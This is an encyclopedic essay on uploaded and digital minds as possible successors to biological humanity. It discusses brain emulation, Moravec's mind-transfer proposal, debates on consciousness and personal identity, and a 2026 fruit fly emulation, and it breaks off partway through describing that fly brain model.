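# Digital and uploaded minds as successors to biological humanity

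## Uploads, posthumans and successors

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It might be an upload, which would reproduce the structure and activity of a particular person's brain, or an artificial intelligence (AI) that engineers built from scratch. Some AI researchers and some transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits) expect digital minds to take humanity's place one day, and some of them would welcome it. A being that takes humanity's place is a successor, whether or not biological humans disappear.

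Copying an uploaded adult, including their skills and memories, would take a computer and very little time, whereas raising a human adult takes about twenty years. This difference affects what digital minds could earn, how they would evolve and what they could claim from everyone else. It also gives practical importance to the moral questions of whether they would have lives worth living and whether that would make it acceptable for them to replace us.

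In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler proposed in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, titled "Darwin among the Machines", that machines were evolving faster than living things and would eventually supplant humanity. Darwin's *Origin of Species* had appeared four years earlier, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that after its publication it became easier to see present humanity as an early phase of evolution. In the 1920s the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal wrote about controlling human heredity and fitting people with bionic implants, and the biologist Julian Huxley later named this outlook transhumanism. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer machines. By the early 1990s transhumanists had begun to organise, first around the Extropy Institute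 in California and then, from 1998, in the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom founded with the philosopher David Pearce.

### From a brain to an upload

Whole brain emulation would produce an upload by scanning one brain in great detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. *Whole Brain Emulation*, by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), is a technical roadmap for doing this, written after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

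The usual proposal for scanning a brain destroys it in the process. Technicians would fix the brain with chemicals after death so that its structure does not decay, embed it in a solid material, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. Kenneth Hayworth wrote an influential version of this plan in 2010, and *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) discusses it as a way to revive people whose brains had been preserved. The slices have to be thin and the images sharp because the finest fibres between neurons are about 50 nanometres across. The Oxford workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A scan of a human brain at roughly this resolution would take up between 2 and 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons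 and colleagues, 2025).

Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, while human proofreaders correct its mistakes. This yields a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. A connectome does not specify how the neurons behave, so modellers must also write equations for every cell and every synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another). These can be as simple as a rule that a neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or detailed enough to model the channels that let ions through the cell's membrane. Either way, modellers must set values such as the strength of each synapse and the excitability of each cell. Electron microscope images contain little of the molecular information needed to set these values, an objection that critics of Hayworth's plan have raised. Zanichelli and colleagues list inferring function from structure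 among the field's unsolved problems. Once the model is complete, a computer runs it, connected to a robotic or simulated body through which it can perceive and act.

The word "emulation" has a precise meaning here. A simulation matches what a system does when seen from outside. An emulation matches it because the same causal process is going on inside, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom put this in symbols. Let a system have a state *x* that changes from one moment to the next by a rule *f*, given inputs *I*, and let a rule *g* turn the state into outputs *O*:

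x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It is an emulation if *F* is also the same rule as *f* once the states are relabelled. A brain is probably chaotic, so tiny errors in a model would grow, and no model could track a brain exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise.

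Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the stored memory or report that it had none.

Much of this depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. An engineer can reproduce what a computer chip does without modelling its electrical currents in detail, because the chip's logic is insensitive to those details. Brain emulation needs a similar cut-off somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions. Most people at the workshop guessed that it lies between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if there is no cut-off. If there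 is one, the builders could succeed without any theory of intelligence, but they would need a list of the parts and the local rules by which the parts affect one another.

### Functionalism

An accurate emulation would count as a mind only if running it were enough to produce one. Functionalism makes this seem possible, because it holds that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on the material it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as an example. Suppose pain is whatever state bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause anxiety, wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body and the desire for the state to stop. In humans, some pattern of neural activity plays this role. If a state of a silicon machine played the same role, the machine would be in pain too. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability"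 for the idea that different physical materials can realise the same mental state.

Whether an upload would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original, is disputed. One reason for doubt is that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, so a simulated brain might not think or feel. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) replies that some properties depend on a system's material and others on its organisation. Simulated rain is not wet, but a simulated computer is still a computer, and Chalmers thinks consciousness resembles computing in this respect. Proponents of biological theories of consciousness disagree.

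Some arguments about uploads do not depend on functionalism. Sandberg and Bostrom note that an emulation able to do a human job requires no strong metaphysical assumption, while an emulation with its own experiences requires multiple realisability. A forecast of how uploads would affect wages could therefore be right even if functionalism is false, but a claim that uploads would have good lives probably requires functionalism to be true.

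### Who the successors might be

An uploaded individual would be the successor closest to us, since it would start with a human's memories, habits and attachments. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) lists some of the attractions of being an upload: it could keep back-up copies in case of accidents, travel as information at the speed of light, and live either in virtual reality or in the physical world through a robot.

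Somebody could speed up an upload, edit its memory or motives, copy the result many times and then edit the copies. After enough rounds of this, the descendants might have little in common with the person whose brain was scanned. Bostrom compares this problem of identity to one in Christian theology, where souls bound for heaven lose so many earthly attributes that a sceptic may doubt they are the same people. He suggests that a person can survive gaining new capacities more easily than losing old ones.

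An AI designed from scratch has no human original, so what it shares with humanity depends on its design and training. A model trained on someone's diary also belongs in this category, however much it sounds like the diarist, because nobody copied the diarist's brain to make it.

"Posthuman" describes what a being can do, whatever it is made of. A person with heavily modified genes could be posthuman while remaining biological. A newly made upload, running at human speed with an ordinary human memory, would be no more intelligent than the person it came from.

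### Transformation, coexistence and extinction

Humanity could give way to successors without anyone dying. People now alive might gradually change themselves through drugs, genetic engineering or implants. Chalmers describes a gradual form of uploading in which tiny devices each learn how one neuron behaves and then replace that neuron, until the whole brain runs on a computer. If everyone chose such a path, the biological species would end. Whether this was a transformation or a mass death would depend on whether the people survived the process.

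In a second scenario, biological humans survive but become a small minority as digital minds multiply. Survival would not guarantee that humans fare well. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Émile P. Torres (2023) imagines posthumans who keep "legacy humans" in pens like sheep or at home like dogs. In the final scenario, biological humans die out, either violently or through a long decline in births, and leave machines or posthumans behind.

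Torres, a philosopher and severe critic of transhumanism, distinguishes three kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. Final extinction happens when the species also leaves no successors. If people built intelligent machines and then gradually died out, the extinction would be terminal but not final. Normative extinction happens when successors exist but lack something they ought to have. The stock example is an AI that kills everyone and then spends eternity making paperclips. Unconscious machines would be another example for those who think that nothing has value without consciousness. Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agent" for a successor that keeps consciousness and pursues activities worth having for their own sake. Usage varies between writers, and a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* applies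 "terminal extinction" to the case with no successors.

The distinction matters because many writers define humanity so broadly that successors count as human. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) cites a definition by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, which covers *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. Under that definition, our species could die out without human extinction having occurred. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) points out that two people may both say they oppose human extinction even though one wants to preserve the species and the other would be glad to see it replaced.

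Torres goes further and accuses transhumanists of not caring whether *Homo sapiens* survives. The charge has some basis in their definitions. Bostrom defines an existential risk by what it would do to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. But people can care about harms that fall outside their definition of the worst catastrophe, and Torres grants that those who use the broad definition may still regard the killing of eight billion humans as a horrible catastrophe.

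### The transhumanist ideal

Bostrom's statement of the ideal is more accommodating to humans than the charge suggests. In *Transhumanist Values* he describes human nature as "a work-in-progress" and argues that the lives open to us are a tiny part of those that are possible. Chimpanzees cannot understand human philosophy or the complexities of human society, and we may be just as unable to imagine what a posthuman would care about. For Bostrom, the core value of transhumanism is to explore these unknown possibilities. He denies that this means trading our values for alien ones. Following the philosopher David Lewis, he suggests that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Some posthuman goods might therefore already be values for us, although nobody alive can appreciate them.

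His conditions are that exploration must not risk destroying intelligent life and that, ideally, everybody should have the chance to become posthuman, not just a small elite. He writes that transhumanism does not require anyone to favour posthumans over humans. But in the same essay he allows that we may prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile than those of the humans who would otherwise exist, and this preference does not depend on any of us becoming posthuman.

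In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. The capacities he considers are healthspan (the ability to stay healthy and active), cognition and emotion. He argues that some posthuman ways of being would be very good, and that becoming posthuman in one of these ways could be very good for most people now alive. He also says that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

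Bostrom extrapolates from what people already want. People pay to avoid deadly risks, and most of the very old choose to go on living. In one survey only 27 per cent of respondents wished to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent thought it would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking to get there. Bostrom takes the gap as a sign that people's stated wishes about lifespan are unreliable. The gap may instead come from the wording, since the first question told respondents to go by their own expectations of old age and the second described a regime that suggests good health. On cognition, he argues that gifted people are at least as eager as others to improve their gifts, which suggests that the benefits continue to the top of the human range, and that it would be odd if they stopped just beyond it. He relies here on anecdote and personal observation, and admits in a footnote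 that some people may have become gifted because they had an unusually strong desire to be.

Bostrom sorts objections to posthumanity into five levels: that it cannot be done, that it would cost or risk too much, that it would harm society, that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, and that even good posthuman lives would not benefit us. He answers only the last two. If he is right, people have a reason to want to become posthuman themselves. But someone who dies and leaves a posthuman stranger behind gains nothing under his second thesis, so a case for replacement must rest on the good of the strangers.

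### Whose well-being counts

How much weight that good should have is a question in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, no matter who has it. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone who exists now or will exist whichever outcome occurs.

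Suppose ten people are alive, and they can either have ten children or leave their resources to a hundred digital minds. The second choice slightly lowers their own lifetime well-being.

| Outcome | Ten people now alive | Those who come later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 10 × 8 = 80 | 10 × 8 = 80 | 160 |
| Digital minds | 10 × 7 = 70 | 100 × 8 = 800 | 870 |

On the total view, the outcome with the digital minds is much better. On the person-affecting view, only the ten count, because the children and the digital minds each exist in just one of the outcomes. Each of the ten loses a point if the digital minds are chosen, so that outcome is worse. If the ten lost nothing, neither outcome would be worse than the other.

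The totals depend on what the successors are like. If the hundred machines have no experiences, their 800 points disappear and the total view favours the children by 160 to 70. If the machines suffer, at minus 8 each, the total drops to minus 730. The person-affecting view, as defined here, does badly in that last case, because it implies that creating a hundred miserable minds is worse only because of the small loss to the ten. Anyone drawn to the view has to add a separate reason against creating such minds.

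The total view also has awkward results. *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) compares two worlds, one of 11 billion people and one of 10 billion, in which a catastrophe kills exactly 10 billion. A person-affecting theorist would consider the two catastrophes equally terrible, but a total utilitarian who expects a long and happy future would consider the second far worse, because nobody is left to have descendants. Some estimates of that future run to 10<sup>58</sup> digital people, which makes final extinction look like the greatest possible loss. Yet terminal extinction need not count as a loss at all on the total view, provided the successors are numerous and live well enough to outweigh what the last humans suffer.

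## Moravec's mind transfer

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the first book-length case for digital successors in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots to overtake people within a few decades, run the economy and eventually spread into space, and he wanted people to think of them as their children. He also described an operation that would move a human mind into a computer, so that anyone who did not want to be left behind could join them.

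A parent can be glad to have a child who is a separate person, but a patient who agrees to Moravec's operation wants to wake up afterwards. That will happen only if the mind in the computer is both conscious and the patient's own.

### Culture overtakes the genes

In *After Life*, an article based on the book, Moravec (1989) estimates that human DNA holds about a billion bits of information, which evolution took at least three billion years to accumulate by trial and error. Animals that could learn could improve faster, because they did not need a new body to try each new behaviour. Language then let people pass on what they had learned, and foresight let them drop a bad plan before acting on it. Moravec treats culture as a second kind of evolution. He argues that, with machines to store and process information, cultural evolution now rediscovers in years techniques that took biological evolution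 millions of years.

Culture still depends on human bodies, but Moravec expected this to end once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. In passages quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* *Mind Children*, he calls the change a "genetic takeover" and predicts that our DNA "will find itself out of a job". He did not regret the prospect. When people die, their genes usually survive in children and other relatives, but much of what they have learned is lost. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's (1989) review of the book for *The New Yorker*, quotes his description of present humans as "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture".

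This argument about speed is a reason to expect machines to win an evolutionary competition, but not a reason to want them to, because the winners could be cruel or unconscious.

To estimate when machines would catch up, Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying about ten results a second, and a vision program needed at least 100 instructions to compute one such result. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by a compromise figure of 10,000:

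10<sup>6</sup> fibres × 10 results per second × 100 instructions × 10<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>13</sup> instructions per second

The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate a supercomputer would reach the target in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty, or around 2030. The compromise figure is rough, but an error of a factor of ten would move these dates by less than seven years. Moravec may also have been measuring the wrong thing, because vision programs match the retina's outputs without copying its inner workings, and an emulation of the whole brain might need far more computing power.

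### The robot surgeon

Moravec found it disappointing that people might spend aeons listening to superior machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering would not help enough, because protein is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and neurons switch less than a thousand times a second. He concluded that an engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", and wanted a way to get the mind out of the brain instead.

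Moravec's patient lies awake with a numbed skull, beside a computer powerful enough to run a human mind. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how brains are built to write a program that models the top layer of tissue. The surgeon runs the program on the computer with the same inputs as the tissue and adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

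Next the patient tests the program. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the neurons near the layer and feed them the program's outputs. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The layer's tissue no longer affects anything, so the surgeon cuts it away and starts on the layer below. Once the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness and silence, the patient looks out from a new robot body.

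The patient stays conscious throughout the surgery and never loses a train of thought. But the button is a weaker test than it appears, because if the program matches the tissue, the rest of the brain receives the same signals whether the button is up or down. The patient would therefore report no difference even if the program contributed no experience of its own.

Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, had already offered several alternatives. A scanner could read the whole brain at once, without surgery. A computer could tap the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two halves, learn to think as the halves do, and take over their work as they aged. Or a portable computer could watch and listen to its owner for years, learn to imitate them, and carry on their life when they died. The imitator would not be an upload, and neither would the language model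 trained on a diary.

After the transfer, the patient could think a thousand times faster, so a month would feel like most of a century. Patients could make backups and travel at light speed, advantages Bostrom would later list, and could also merge their memories with those of their copies or of other people. Patients who survived the surgery might not survive these later changes, since Moravec predicted that in the long run "you will remember mostly other people's experiences" and that life, death and identity would lose their present meaning.

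### Pattern identity

Many people would say that such an operation only makes a copy and that the patient dies on the table. Moravec attributed this worry to an assumption he called body identity, that a person is the stuff of a particular human body. He proposed pattern identity instead, the view that a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body" and the rest is "mere jelly". He concluded that anything that preserves the process preserves the person.

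Moravec compared a person to a message. "I am not jelly" is one message, however many books contain it, and it lasts until the last copy is gone and everyone has forgotten it. He argued that if a machine scanned a traveller, took the body apart and sent the information to two receivers that each built an identical body, both would be the traveller.

People change, however, so two active copies would gradually become two people. Moravec argued that destroying one of them immediately would kill nobody, because everything the traveller might have done would still be possible, but that destroying one after a year would be murder. The loss would grow as the copies diverged, so someone with a recent backup would have less to fear from a fatal accident. He admitted that people with backups would probably still fear death, and attributed this to instincts that evolved when nobody had a copy.

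### Machines as descendants

Moravec's hopes for robots did not depend on anyone having the operation. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) recounts that he wrote in 1987 that machines would come to surpass everything we know and that we could take pride in them "when they refer to themselves as our descendants". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in Elon University's *Superhumanism*, he called the robots "a continuation of us". He said they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it.

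But unlike a new generation of children, the robots would not keep the human species going. Leithauser made this point in 1989, writing that individuals might live forever in Moravec's world, but the species whose hopes had formed around a life of seventy years would vanish.

The comparison with children also assumes that parents have some say in how their children turn out. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) retells, in Chinese, an interview in which Moravec discussed this at 77, after many years out of public life. He said AI was broadly on the course he had predicted. In the 1980s, though, he had expected engineers to write every detail of the robots' motives. He had a low opinion of artificial neural networks, and in *After Life* he ranked them with slugs as learners. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that acquire their abilities through training. Moravec now doubts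 that people can control such systems, and thinks humanity will have to make way for them in any case.

In the same interview he recalled a debate in Germany with the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who described the replacement of biological humans as genocide. Moravec privately thought that no species lasts forever. But the fact that every person dies does not make it acceptable to kill one. Moravec also said that he does not want to be uploaded himself, because it sounds uncomfortable and rather painful.

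Moravec's ideas are popular again among people who build AI. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (May 2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were lucky to be the last generation of humans who would need to think about procreating biologically, because they could upload their consciousness instead. The account is one guest's paraphrase, so it does not show how many people in the industry agree. Wright describes Moravec's vision as an early source of the transhumanism that many powerful figures in technology now hold. Huxiu traces his influence through the internet mailing lists of the 1990s, where Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson discussed the questions he had raised.

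### Would the upload be conscious?

Leithauser enjoyed the book but complained that Moravec had skipped its most important question, whether a machine could duplicate a mind. Moravec wanted to give robots one signal for success and another for trouble. He proposed to call these "pleasure" and "pain", and soon dropped the quotation marks. But a signal can make a robot stop what it is doing without the robot feeling pain. Leithauser guessed that most experts would side with Moravec, but he thought the matter too contentious to take for granted.

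Chalmers has since supplied an argument, based on an operation much like Moravec's. He assumes that a computer can calculate everything that matters about how each part of the brain responds to its inputs. Surgeons could then replace the parts one by one with artificial ones that respond in exactly the same way. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each new part affects its neighbours just as the old one did. The person therefore behaves as before, and goes on saying that they are conscious.
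2. During the replacement, consciousness must do one of three things: disappear suddenly, fade gradually or remain throughout.
3. If it disappears suddenly, a single replacement switches it off. Surgeons could divide that replacement into ten smaller ones and ask the same question again. Eventually either consciousness fades across several small steps, or the replacement of one neuron, or a fragment of a neuron, destroys a complete inner life. Chalmers considers the second possibility extremely unlikely.
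4. If it fades, there are people midway who have lost a large part of their experience. They might see only in black and white, or have no experience of sound, while describing colours and music as well as ever and believing that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious being could be so badly wrong about its own experience.
5. Consciousness therefore probably remains throughout, and the complete upload has it too.

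Chalmers takes this as support for functionalism. If he is right, Moravec's patient would wake up with the same kinds of experience as before.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. People whose brain damage has made them blind sometimes deny it, so a person can be badly mistaken about their own experience. But such patients usually have other impairments, whereas the person in Chalmers's example reasons perfectly well. Someone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue can reply that the surgeons designed the new parts to preserve reasoning and speech, so the person would insist that all was well whether or not experience was fading. On that view, the mistake is strange, but we should expect the operation to produce it.

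Chalmers predicts that the argument would hardly be necessary once partial uploads were common, because few people would believe that friends and relatives who behaved normally had lost consciousness. He is probably right about that, but people would be judging by behaviour, which would be the same whether or not the uploads were conscious.

The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Nobody can explain how silicon could produce experience, but Chalmers observes that nobody can explain how neurons do it either. He knows of no difference in principle between the two, so he thinks the default assumption should be that both can produce experience.

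*AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) proposes such a difference between organisms and software. Belrose, a former AI interpretability researcher, once took for granted that a sufficiently advanced AI could be conscious, but now thinks that every theory of AI consciousness leads to absurd conclusions. Software can be copied, reset and rerun without limit, on hardware that engineers have made as predictable as they can. An organism organises itself, keeps learning and forgetting in ways that nobody can reverse, and cannot be paused or backed up. Belrose thinks consciousness is about living irreversibly in this way.

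Belrose is writing about AI, but the argument would exclude uploads too, since Moravec liked them because they could be copied and restored. One objection is that a copying machine could exist without anyone using it. If someone invented a way to record a living brain and rebuild it exactly as it had been an hour earlier, living people would also have a backup, and it would be odd if they stopped being conscious the moment the inventor switched the machine on. Belrose could answer that consciousness depends on the kind of process going on inside the organism, regardless of what others can do to it from outside. An upload that learned continuously and never returned to an earlier state might then meet the condition, unless it lacked some other necessary property of flesh.

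Other theorists tie consciousness to physical structure without requiring biology. According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a unified whole. An ordinary computer could calculate everything that a brain does and still have little or no consciousness, because its circuits could influence one another in a much simpler way. Hardware wired like a brain might have a great deal. If the theory is right, it matters whether surgeons put silicon circuits where the neurons were or, as in Moravec's operation, transfer the neurons' functions to a separate computer. Supporters of the theory have to accept that his patient's experience would disappear without the patient noticing, the result that Chalmers finds hard to believe.

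### Would it be the same person?

Even if the upload is conscious, it might be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has experiences just like his. Chalmers would still be dead if someone killed him and spared the twin.

Copying makes the difficulty worse. If a scanner can send the contents of a brain to one computer, it can send them to two. Philosophers call this the branching problem, and Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, sets it out with the logic of identity. Let *x* be the original person and let *y* and *z* be the two uploads. Each upload has the same claim to be the original, so if one of them is, both are:

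x = y and x = z, therefore y = z

But *y* and *z* are two people, who may be in different rooms thinking different thoughts. So neither is *x*. An ordinary single upload is made the same way as each of them, which suggests that it is not *x* either.

The usual answer is to add a rule that a person survives as an upload only if there is just one. Olson considers the rule arbitrary because it does not explain how making a second copy could kill someone who would have survived the making of the first. The rule also implies that a harmless scan could end a person's existence. If a scanner read a brain without damaging it and somebody started an upload from the data, two people would have an equal psychological claim to be the original, so by the rule neither would be. Olson remarks that Martians could be scanning his brain from a distance as he writes, in which case he might cease to exist without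 anybody noticing.

Some philosophers say that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them. After a harmless scan, that being would be the person with the original body, and after a destructive scan, it would be the upload. This view gives the answers most people expect, but it makes a person's survival depend on whether someone else exists.

Olson thinks these puzzles result from a simpler mistake. People appear to be material things, specifically animals. A material thing can exchange all its matter over time, as living bodies do, but not all at once. Nobody can send a stone or a dog by telegraph, because a telegraph carries information, not matter. Likewise, scanning may harm or destroy a human organism, but it cannot turn the organism into information and move it to a computer. Olson thinks the same is true if a person is only a brain, since a brain is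 also a material thing.

Moravec would say that a person is a pattern, not a material thing. On that view, two computers that run the same pattern contain one person, much as two copies of *Moby-Dick* contain one novel, and the branching problem disappears. Olson replies that people think, fall asleep and wake up, whereas patterns of this sort cannot change or do anything. When someone rearranges a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs form a new pattern, but the square does not become round.

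Moravec described a person as a process as well as a pattern. Treating people as processes explains how a person can change, which treating them as patterns does not. But a process happens in a particular place, so two computers running the same program carry out two processes from the first instant. Moravec can explain how two copies could be one person if he treats people as patterns, but if he treats them as processes, he again has to say which of the two is the patient.

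Olson thinks the best defence of uploading treats people as extended in time as well as in space, with earlier and later stages as their parts. Two uploads could then be two people who shared every stage before the scan, like railway lines that share a track before they diverge, so no single thing would have to be two things. The question would then be whether the stages before and after the scan are parts of one life. Olson suggests they are only if the person before the scan has a selfish reason to care about the person after it.

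### Whether identity matters

The philosopher Derek Parfit denied that identity was what people should care about. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he discussed a case in which surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into separate bodies, and each half keeps many of the original person's mental characteristics. As Chalmers summarises Parfit's view, the original person is identical to neither of the two resulting people but is related to both in the way that matters when we hope to go on living. Chalmers calls this relation survival. On this view, a person could survive as several uploads without being identical to any of them. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply an optimist about uploading can make to the branching problem, although it leaves practical questions open, such as which survivor owns the original person's house.

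Olson tests this view with a thought experiment in which kidnappers scan him harmlessly, start an upload from the scan, and let him choose whether they torture the upload or the man who still has his body. If uploading preserves everything that matters, a selfish person should have no preference, but Olson would much rather they tortured the upload. Moravec could attribute this preference to the same outdated instincts that make people with backups fear death. Olson is not very confident that his reactions show what is in his interest.

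The kidnapping also differs from the operation Moravec recommends, because Olson's body survives it. Someone could hold that an upload gives you what matters only when no other survivor has a better claim. Olson replies that he knows of no philosopher who holds this view, and that Parfit's arguments assume that what matters between two people cannot depend on whether a third exists. If that assumption is right, the kidnapping is an objection to destructive uploading too.

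Philosophers are divided about a closely related case. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person could survive a machine that destroyed their body and rebuilt it elsewhere from new matter, and 31 per cent thought the person would die. Of those who explain identity by psychological continuity, 67 per cent chose survival, compared with 12 per cent of those who explain it biologically.

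### Gradual replacement or scan-and-copy

Chalmers argues that a slow transfer is safer. If surgeons replaced 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job, Dave after one month would surely still be Dave. If each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's, then the Dave of month 100, who has no biological brain left, is the Dave who started. A critic could say that one of the replacements kills him, but surgeons could replace one neuron at a time, and it is hard to believe that losing one neuron is fatal. Dave might instead die gradually, but Chalmers points out that the matter in our brains also changes over the years, and we do not usually think that this is killing us.

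He then speeds the process up. If the surgeons took only hours and Dave stayed awake, his consciousness would continue unbroken from start to finish, and it would be difficult to say when he died. Taking minutes seems no worse than taking hours, and seconds no worse than minutes. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, so the case for gradual replacement also becomes a case for scan-and-copy.

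A sceptic can reject the last step. If shipbuilders replace a ship's planks one at a time, most people would say it is still the same ship, but a duplicate built from new timber is a second ship. The intermediate stages may be what preserves the first ship, and they may preserve Dave too. Chalmers regards this as the pessimist's best reply. He is confident that gradual uploading is the safest kind and reasonably confident that people would survive it, but he would hesitate before undergoing a destructive scan. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has turned this sort of doubt into a practical wager against uploading.

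Olson accepts that gradual uploading may escape some of the puzzles, and thinks a branching case would be much harder to construct for it. He doubts that anyone believes a person could move to a computer slowly but not all at once, because it is hard to see what would explain the difference. But Moravec's equipment would make branching fairly easy. The surgeon could load each layer's program onto two computers, give both the same inputs and let them take turns controlling the patient's nerves. By the end there would be two minds with equally good claims to be the patient.

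Olson's own rule about matter seems to favour the slow method, since it allows a material thing to exchange all its parts as long as it does not do so at once. How much this helps depends on what the patient is. A brain might survive as an artificial brain, but going slowly makes no difference to an animal, because the animal dies beside the computer at the end of Moravec's operation.

Even if the operation safely moved a patient's mind into a computer, later moves would rely on scan-and-copy. Moravec's uploads restore themselves from tape, travel by laser and leave old computers for better ones, and each time a machine reads out the whole mind and starts it again somewhere else. An upload unwilling to risk scan-and-copy would have to give up most of the advantages that made Moravec want the operation.

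### Conscious successors who are not us

If uploads are conscious and Olson is right about identity, each patient would die in the operation, and a new person would wake up with false memories of having been the patient. The mistake would be hard to discover, because uploads would sincerely report that they had survived, and the people still waiting their turn would have good reason to trust them. Every member of a society could die this way, and the uploads that replaced them would celebrate the procedure as a success.

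On the total view, that could still be a good outcome if the new people lived long and happy lives. On a person-affecting view, every patient with years left to live would lose them, and the uploads' happiness would not make up for it. The loss would be small if people uploaded only when they were about to die. If the scan did no damage, there would be no deaths, and the upload would be something like a child who remembered its parent's life. One person could have thousands of such children, and Carl Shulman and Bostrom have examined how much weight each copy's interests should have. If Parfit is right, a patient has much less reason to fear the operation, because an upload would preserve what matters even if it was strictly a different individual.

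Moravec's wider case for successors does not depend on uploads being the same people as the originals. He never claimed that robots built from scratch would be the people who built them, and he was proud of them anyway. Conscious uploads would have a stronger claim than those robots to be called our descendants. But in 1986 he also presented mind transfer as a personal escape, his solution to "the annoying certainty that we will be overtaken" by machines. If the transferred minds belong to new people, everyone now alive will still be overtaken, and nobody has a selfish reason to have the operation.

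## The fruit fly emulation of 2026

Moravec's robot surgeon needed a program that could do the job of living brain tissue. On 8 March 2026, the head of Eon Systems, a small San Francisco company, announced that the company had such a program for an insect. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" and presented it as a step towards human uploads that could keep up with superintelligent AI. Videos showed a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean itself when dust built up, and then eating. Millions of people saw the posts, and within days neuroscientists objected that Eon had not uploaded anything.

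### What Eon ran

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues had already made the brain model public in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They built it from FlyWire, a connectome of one adult female fly's brain with roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Philip Shiu later became Eon's head of engineering.

Shiu's team gave every neuron the same simple rule, which neuroscientists call leaky integrate-and-fire. A neuron has a voltage *v* that drifts back towards a resting value of −52 millivolts (mV), while input *g* from other neurons pushes it up or down:

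20 ms × dv/dt = (−52 mV − v) + g

If *v* rises above −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to rest and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Each neuron it connects to then receives a brief change in its own input:

Δg = ± n × 0.275 mV

Here *n* is the number of synapses between the two neurons. The sign is positive if the first neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. The team inferred the sign from the neurotransmitter the neuron probably releases. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire. The team adjusted only the 0.275, and the other numbers came from the wiring or from earlier studies. No neuron in the model fires until somebody stimulates it, and the connections never change.

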